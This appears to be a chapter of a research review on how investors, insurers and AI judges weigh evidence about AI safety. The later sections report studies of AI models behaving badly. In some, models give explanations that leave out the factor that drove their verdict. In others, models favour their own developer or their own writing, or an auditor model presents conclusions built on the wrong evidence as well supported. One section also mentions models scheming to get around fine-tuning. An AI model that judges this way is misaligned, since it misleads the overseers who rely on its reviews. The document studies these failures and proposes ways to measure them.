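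The participants' stated weights matched the inferred ones poorly, and the match got worse when they had more information. Yet their decisions were very consistent, following stable rules that they could not describe well. Their past decisions might therefore predict the next one better than their own explanations would.

The effect of extra information may be partly an artefact. If participants judged the same number of ventures but had more facts about each, the inferred weights would have been noisier, and noise makes any gap look larger. The participants' consistency reduces this problem but does not remove it.

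In a 1999 experiment, entrepreneurship researcher Dean Shepherd found a more specific error when he compared the decision rules venture capitalists "espoused" with those they had "in use". The investors overstated the importance of minor criteria and understated that of major ones. Slovic and Lichtenstein had reported the same pattern among people making judgments in other fields almost thirty years earlier. An AI investor who makes this error could mention six safety criteria when the decision depends on one or two.

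In *New venture strategy and profitability* (2000), Shepherd and two colleagues studied what drives these decisions. According to Khanin, the participants were 66 venture capitalists from 47 firms. When judging how profitable a new venture would be, they gave the most weight to its managers' industry experience, followed by competition, the timing of market entry and the venture's ability to educate customers. Economic theory suggests that the right timing depends on other features of the market, but participants adjusted for this only a little. They mostly added up separate criteria, as the simple regression assumes.

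The auditors Ashton studied described their weights accurately, but they had only six facts to judge. Investors in AI developers have far more, so they may describe their own weights no more accurately than the venture capitalists did.

More information can also make investors too sure of themselves. *Shaping and furthering core conversations in entrepreneurship research* (Brundin, Henrekson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2001 experiment by Zacharakis and Shepherd in which most venture capitalists were overconfident. The two researchers argued that accumulated information gives investors the illusion that they know more than others. If the same happens in AI, a 200-page risk report from a developer could make investors more confident in their verdict and less able to explain it.

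Investors who already own part of a company may also read evidence about it differently. Khanin asked 40 venture capitalists to imagine that they had finished their checks on a venture and were 50% likely to fund it, then asked how various pieces of good news would change that figure. The same news raised it more when they imagined they had already invested in the company. These answers were hypothetical, and some of the difference could be sensible because existing investors know the managers better. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to treat a developer's current backers separately from prospective ones.

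### Why prices do not reveal the weight of safety

It can be hard to tell from a funding deal whether investors are paying for safety. The start-up Safe Superintelligence reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without having released a product. Its co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Venture capitalists put a lot of weight on the team, so they might have paid as much for a company of his with a different name and goal.

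The terms of a deal are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's investors bought shares even though the company had set up a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The investors may have valued the trust as protection against reckless decisions, or they may have disliked it but accepted it because they expected the company to grow fast. Only the price of the same shares without the trust could show which explanation is right, and nobody has offered shares on those terms.

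Share prices change daily, so researchers can compare a price before and after an event. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot included a false answer about a space telescope. But Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have cared less about the error than about the sign that Google was falling behind. The error was also more a matter of product quality than of safety.

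Most safety news would move a share price too little for an event study to detect. In these studies, researchers estimate how a share would have moved with the rest of the market, then measure how far its actual movement differed. Suppose the daily difference for a company worth $3 trillion has a standard deviation of 1.5%. An event would have to change the company's value by about 3%, or $90 billion, before researchers could distinguish it from an ordinary day. They would almost certainly miss a safety incident that investors thought would cost the company $10 billion.

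It is even harder to tell from share prices how investors weigh poor safety ratings. The AI Safety Index relies largely on public documents, so investors may already know much of what it reports. Alphabet and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising. If their shares did not move when the grades came out, investors may have expected the grades or ignored them, or AI safety may have been too small a part of the companies' value to matter.

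Documents for stock market listings contain direct statements about safety, such as the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" in Anthropic's leaked prospectus. Such warnings reveal little about the company or its investors. American companies have a strong incentive to list every serious risk they can think of, because shareholders can sue over one they left out. A careful developer and a careless one could therefore use almost the same words. The price investors pay reflects the warning together with revenue, growth and everything else in the document.

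Enforcement could in principle provide better evidence. In American law, a false statement to investors generally counts as fraud only if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would think it important. A ruling that a false safety claim was material would establish that safety matters to a reasonable investor, though not how much.

Well-known cases have not been about safety claims. In March 2024, for example, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Proving that a company did not use AI is much easier than proving that it knew its model was more dangerous than it claimed. A shortage of cases about safety claims would therefore not show that investors ignore such claims.

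### What insurers charge for and refuse to cover

Insurers could provide the clearest evidence, because they price each customer's risk. A premium has to cover the expected claims, the insurer's costs and a profit. Suppose an insurer thinks a company has a 2% chance each year of a claim for $10 million. Expected claims are then $200,000 a year. If the company adds a monitoring system that the insurer believes would halve the risk, expected claims fall to $100,000 a year, and the insurer could afford to cut the annual premium by $100,000.

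The discount an insurer actually gives for monitoring shows, in dollars, how much weight it puts on the monitoring. If the discount is only $30,000, the insurer may doubt that the monitoring works, or it may be keeping part of the saving because it has few competitors. A researcher could tell which by asking several insurers to quote for two applications that differ only in the monitoring.

An insurer's financial interest in safety stops at the policy's limit, much as a shareholder's stops at the value of her shares. If the limit is $10 million, a disaster that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 million. Insurers can also exclude a whole category of harm from coverage, and some have started to do this with AI.

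Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a company's general liability policy, the policy does not cover injury or damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, such as those that protect directors against lawsuits. It extends to almost any use of AI.

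Insurers may exclude AI-related claims because one flaw could affect many customers at once, even if each customer has good evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and will get more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single flaw makes it fail everywhere, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected number is still ten, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. A customer can't remove this risk by proving that its own controls are excellent, because the risk depends on how many others use the same model.

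Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, and they ask for evidence first. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses the AI system before offering cover, and the policy pays if the system's performance later falls too far below its original level. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018 and also examines the model first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to audits against a standard it helped to create.

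These insurers can ask for test results because they mostly cover failures that happen often enough to measure, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers. A few thousand trials can establish an error rate of 5% quite precisely, but they would reveal almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe, for the same reasons that any clean run of tests is limited evidence. So the market gives companies much more reason to collect evidence about ordinary errors than about the worst harms.

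*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance, auditing, purchasing rules and investors' checks can all give companies financial reasons to develop AI responsibly. The argument is strongest where the company or its insurer pays for the harm. If they can exclude the harm from coverage, cap what they pay or leave the losses to the victims, the incentive has to come from someone else.

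### A study that would measure investors' weights

A vignette study could separate the effect of safety on a price from the effects of other factors. Shepherd and Zacharakis (1999), in *Conjoint analysis*, recommended this approach for studying venture capitalists' decisions, instead of asking them about those decisions afterwards.

*How to Disclose?* (2026) tested how statements about AI use affect small backers of creative projects. The study took real statements from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and used a language model to reverse one aspect of each, such as how much of the work AI had done. Participants saw one version and said whether they would pledge money. They were less willing to pledge when AI had done more of the work, because they thought the creator was less competent. The study concerns the use of AI rather than its safety, and Kickstarter backers do not get shares. But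 it shows that funders may judge a person's competence by a statement about technology, and AI investors could do the same when a developer admits that a test went badly.

In a study of AI investors, each participant would repeatedly choose between two imaginary developers, which would vary in their outside tests, record in use, safety rating, management team, revenue growth and the valuation at which the investor could buy shares. Including the valuation lets the researcher express in dollars how much weight an investor gives the other factors. For example, if having strong outside tests instead of weak ones raises an investor's chance of choosing a developer as much as cutting its valuation from $110 billion to $100 billion does, the stronger tests are worth $10 billion of valuation to her.

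The researcher should also vary who would pay for a disaster. Half the participants could read that the law makes developers fully liable for any harm, and the other half that it largely protects developers from liability. If strong safety evidence matters only to the first group, investors are pricing the risk to the company. If it matters almost as much to the second group, investors may fear regulation or bad publicity, or they may care about the harm itself. Asking participants why would help, but given the experiments on venture capitalists, the researcher shouldn't rely on the answers alone.

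Recruiting enough investors for a study would be difficult but possible. Block et al. (2019), in *Private equity investment criteria*, contacted 15,600 investment professionals, and 749 (4.8%) took part. They made 26 decisions each, or 19,474 in total. At that response rate, a study that needed 200 participants would have to contact about 4,200 people. Few people have invested in frontier AI developers, so the researcher might have to include investors in other technology companies and check whether they weigh the criteria differently.

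Participants should also state their own weights and whether they already own shares in an AI developer, since existing investors may be more easily impressed. Insurers could take part in a version of the same study by quoting premiums for hypothetical applicants. This would be closer to their normal work than choosing between start-ups, and their answers would be in dollars.

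## AI models as judges of safety evidence

Researchers can infer from a judge's verdicts how heavily it weighs each piece of evidence, and this is much easier with a language model than with a person. An auditor in a vignette study tires after rating a few dozen files, and she may remember a file she has already seen. A model can judge the same file a thousand times with no memory of its earlier verdicts, so a researcher can change one item in the file and see how the verdicts shift.

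How AI models weigh safety evidence matters because they may take over part of the reviewing. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They warn that people who review such a case by hand may check its presentation instead of its argument.

*JudgeProfile* used the choices of 21 AI judges between answers in 50,013 pairs to infer how much weight each judge gave to different features of an answer, a large-scale form of policy capturing. Each judge's weights were stable across separate parts of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61.

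Even when two AI judges preferred different answers, they agreed 86% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality, such as detail. ESG agencies showed roughly the opposite pattern, since most of their disagreement came from how they measured each criterion and very little from how they weighted it. But the AI judges agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy, so measurement still matters for some of the most important criteria.

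### Models that review assurance cases

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, including one for a painkiller pump and one for part of a self-driving car. The cases followed Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw an argument as a tree of claims and evidence. Each model judged whether the links between claims and evidence were clear, whether the structure contained errors, whether the case was complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstood defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The team used three styles of instruction and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

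The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their average scores fell between 2.5 and 3.75. The models agreed about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because it counts any two different scores as a disagreement, even a 2 and a 3.

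One of the study's researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each of the models' reviews was, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. On a scale where 1 is best, average usefulness ranged from 3.15 to 4.65 with plain instructions and from 1.55 to 3.95 with step-by-step ones. The study had no human verdicts to compare with the models' verdicts, so these ratings don't show how often the models would agree with human reviewers.

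Typical errors included overlooking duplicate labels and unfinished claims. The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different claims, only one of which lacked evidence, but Gemini reported that both did. The models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given them. A model reviewing a redacted risk report could similarly conclude that the developer lacks evidence that was only redacted. Current models are far more capable than these four, so they probably make fewer such errors, but a new study would still need expert verdicts to measure their accuracy.

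### Evidence from the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows why it can be wrong to infer how a reviewer weighs evidence from the evidence she cites. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The passages and instructions stayed the same while the supporting evidence varied across ten conditions, giving 600 reports. Human reviewers scored the 240 reports from four of these conditions.

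In the first condition, the auditor received extracts from the passage and notes on it. In the second, it received internal evidence from tools that inspect how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processes the passage. In the third, it received both. In the fourth, it received internal evidence from a different case without being told. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, where higher is better except for misuse of evidence.

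| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited about 10.1 pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence came from the case being audited and 9.7 when it came from a different case. All 60 reports written with the wrong case's evidence got the worst possible score for misuse of evidence, yet 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could still read the passage. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would have approved most of these reports and assumed that the citations supported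 them.

How often the auditor cited evidence was also a poor guide to that evidence's influence. Replacing the right internal evidence with the wrong evidence lowered correctness by about one point, but the number of citations barely changed. Which type of evidence appeared to matter more also depended on whether citations were counted in total or as a share of the items available. With the right internal evidence, the auditor cited summaries of the words Gemma was likely to produce 232 times and labels for Gemma's internal features 68 times, but it cited 34% of the available summaries and 93% of the available labels.

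Yoo suggests adding a condition where the auditor can see the evidence but is not allowed to cite it, which would measure the evidence's influence separately from its citation. The experiment used one small auditor model and did not test people. Still, a human reviewer might cite an outside test because readers expect her to, even if she had made up her mind before reading it.

### A panel of fifty copies

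In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues used a language model to estimate probabilities rather than to review whole documents. They ran a Delphi study in which 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst, replaced the human experts. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

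On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in a safety case on cyberattacks. It estimated probabilities of 62% to 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points.

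That consistency makes the procedure reproducible, but the estimates could still be inaccurate. Copies of one model probably make many of the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for overlapping tests gives 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), so the 50 copies are worth about two independent experts. Giving more weight to copies whose answers stay the same doesn't help if those answers are wrong. The forecasting questions are also a limited check, because nobody yet knows the right probability for most of the defeaters.

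The confidence estimates must be very precise. In a fragment of the safety case with seven parts that must all hold, each part needs 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). An error of a few percentage points in each estimate could change the verdict.

### What judges explain and what changes their scores

A model's explanation can omit something that strongly affected its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of answers to factual questions and between pairs of stories. They attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. GPT-4o chose a factual answer 30 percentage points more often when its label was 2025 and the other's was 1950 than when the labels were reversed. Its explanations never mentioned the date. For stories, the effect on Claude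 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either.

Explanations could also mention a factor that had little effect on the choice. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual choices, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only three points. Some labels, such as an answer's date, may be relevant, since a recent answer to a scientific question is more likely to be up to date. A model may be right to use such a label, but its explanation should mention it.

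Giving an AI judge a list of criteria can make it easier to sway. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small models compared pairs of summaries with the same content, one of which the researchers had padded with redundant text. With plain instructions, padding shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary. When the judges had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it shifted 9% to 14%. A more confident tone had similar effects.

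The judges resisted both tricks best when they had to record quotations and notes on each criterion before giving any scores, with a shift of at most 2%. With this method, they also declared far more ties, the right answer for summaries with the same content. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences between the methods may be noise. *JudgeProfile* likewise found that naming criteria does not reliably determine how much weight a judge gives them. Giving one model a list of six criteria improved its verdicts but moved its weights further from the intended ones.

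The order in which a judge sees two answers can affect its choice too, so *JudgeProfile* presented every pair in both orders. It left two judges out of some analyses because the order affected them so strongly. The direction of the scale can also affect scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers in a rubric, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", and then converted the scores back to the original scale. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score with both versions 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 82%.

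When nothing changed, Gemma repeated its own score 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and four for GPT-5.4, so the two judges look about equally consistent if only their agreement after the reversal is compared.

### Swapping the developer's name

The same comparison can test whether a developer's name affects a model's verdict on a safety file. Suppose a researcher gives the model one file 50 times with Developer A's name and 50 times with Developer B's, and changes nothing else. The numbers here are invented. The model accepts the safety claim 36 times under A's name (72%) and 26 times under B's (52%), a difference of 20 points. The standard error of that difference is

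√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 50) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 1 to 39 points. The name probably matters, but the test can't say whether it matters slightly or enormously. With 200 judgments each way and the same acceptance rates, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 29 points.

Two batches of 50 answers under the *same* name would also differ. If the model accepts the claim 62% of the time regardless of the name, about one pair of batches in 20 would differ by 19 points or more. The observed difference is only slightly larger than that. A researcher who tested 20 irrelevant details this way should expect about one to look influential by chance. Setting the model to give its most likely answer every time would remove most of this noise, but the researcher would then learn little more from 50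 nearly identical answers than from one.

Judging one file more times also can't show whether the model favours A in general. Suppose the researcher tests ten files, and the name's effect averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 15 between files. The 95% interval for the average effect is then about −3 to 19 points, which includes zero, so the preference in the first file may be peculiar to that file.

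A researcher can measure the weight a model gives to a developer's name by comparing the effect of changing the name with the effect of changing something else in the file. Suppose switching the name from developer A to developer B lowers acceptance by 20 points, and cutting the outside tests from 20 days to two lowers it by 40. The name change then counts half as much as the cut in testing. If the model had said beforehand that names count for nothing, it has a weighting gap, a difference between the weight it stated and the weight it gave. Considering the name may still be reasonable, because B may have a record of hiding bad results. The researcher must also replace product names and other details that identify the developer, or the model may work out whose file it is.

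A name swap tests whether an AI judge responds to something it may have no reason to consider. Researchers should also check that it responds to things that ought to matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this for science by inserting errors into real papers to see whether AI reviewers detected them. Researchers could likewise insert a known flaw into a safety file, such as a test in which the developer gave the model being tested no useful tools.

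### What the results say about people

A model's preference for one developer's name is not evidence that human auditors share it. Models may pick up human biases from the writing they learn from, but training can also add or remove biases. The gap between models' verdicts and their explanations resembles what Nisbett and Wilson reported in people, though the causes may differ. *JudgeProfile* compared models with people directly by having seven people judge 23 cases. Like the models, they agreed much more about the qualities of the answers (92%) than about which answer was better (62%), but the sample was very small and the researchers had chosen the cases.

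Testing people for a name effect is harder because an auditor who sees the same file twice may notice the changed name, so each auditor should see only one version. With ten auditors per version and a standard deviation of 15 points between auditors' ratings, the two average ratings would have to differ by about 14 points before researchers could rule out chance.

The way a model weighs evidence can also directly shape human verdicts. The students in Park and colleagues' experiment submitted nearly all their AI-drafted reports unedited, and busy auditors might do the same. If several auditors used the same model, their agreement would be less reassuring than it looked, because they could all share a bias from the model.

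### When a model judges its own developer

Few companies make the most capable models, so an auditor who uses one may be asking it to judge its own developer or a direct competitor. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story was about their own developer, after allowing for how they discussed other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism.

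The bias depends on the task. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and varied only the company in which the user was thinking of investing. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, while GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased.

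In another experiment, closer to an audit, Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

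Removing names may not stop an AI judge from favoring its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges ranked it, and that hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. A judge may prefer text like its own. If a developer drafts its safety case with its own model, an auditor who uses that model could give the case too much credit even with the company's name removed.

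Some of AI judges' apparent favouritism towards their own answers is general leniency. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which tested judges of chatbots' psychological safety, Gemini gave its own answers an average score of 4.14, while two other judges gave them 3.16. But Gemini was lenient overall, flagging failures in 9.7% of conversational turns involving a crisis, compared with Claude's 30.8%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, adjusted for how strict each judge was and still found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

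*GAUGE* (2026) compared two AI models as judges of AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference between the judges' ratings was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. This could mean that Opus favours Claude agents, that GPT-5.5 marks them down, or both. The choice of judge hardly changed the agents' ranking, but a safety review usually has a pass mark, and 0.75 points could decide whether a system passes.

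An auditor can reduce the problem by using judges from several companies and excluding any model that comes from the system's developer or whose output appears in the safety case. Competitors' models may have biases of their own, so each judge should assess files from every developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used a similar crossed design to measure how much judges favor their own model family. Auditors could then publish how much each judge's verdicts changed when the developer's name was swapped.
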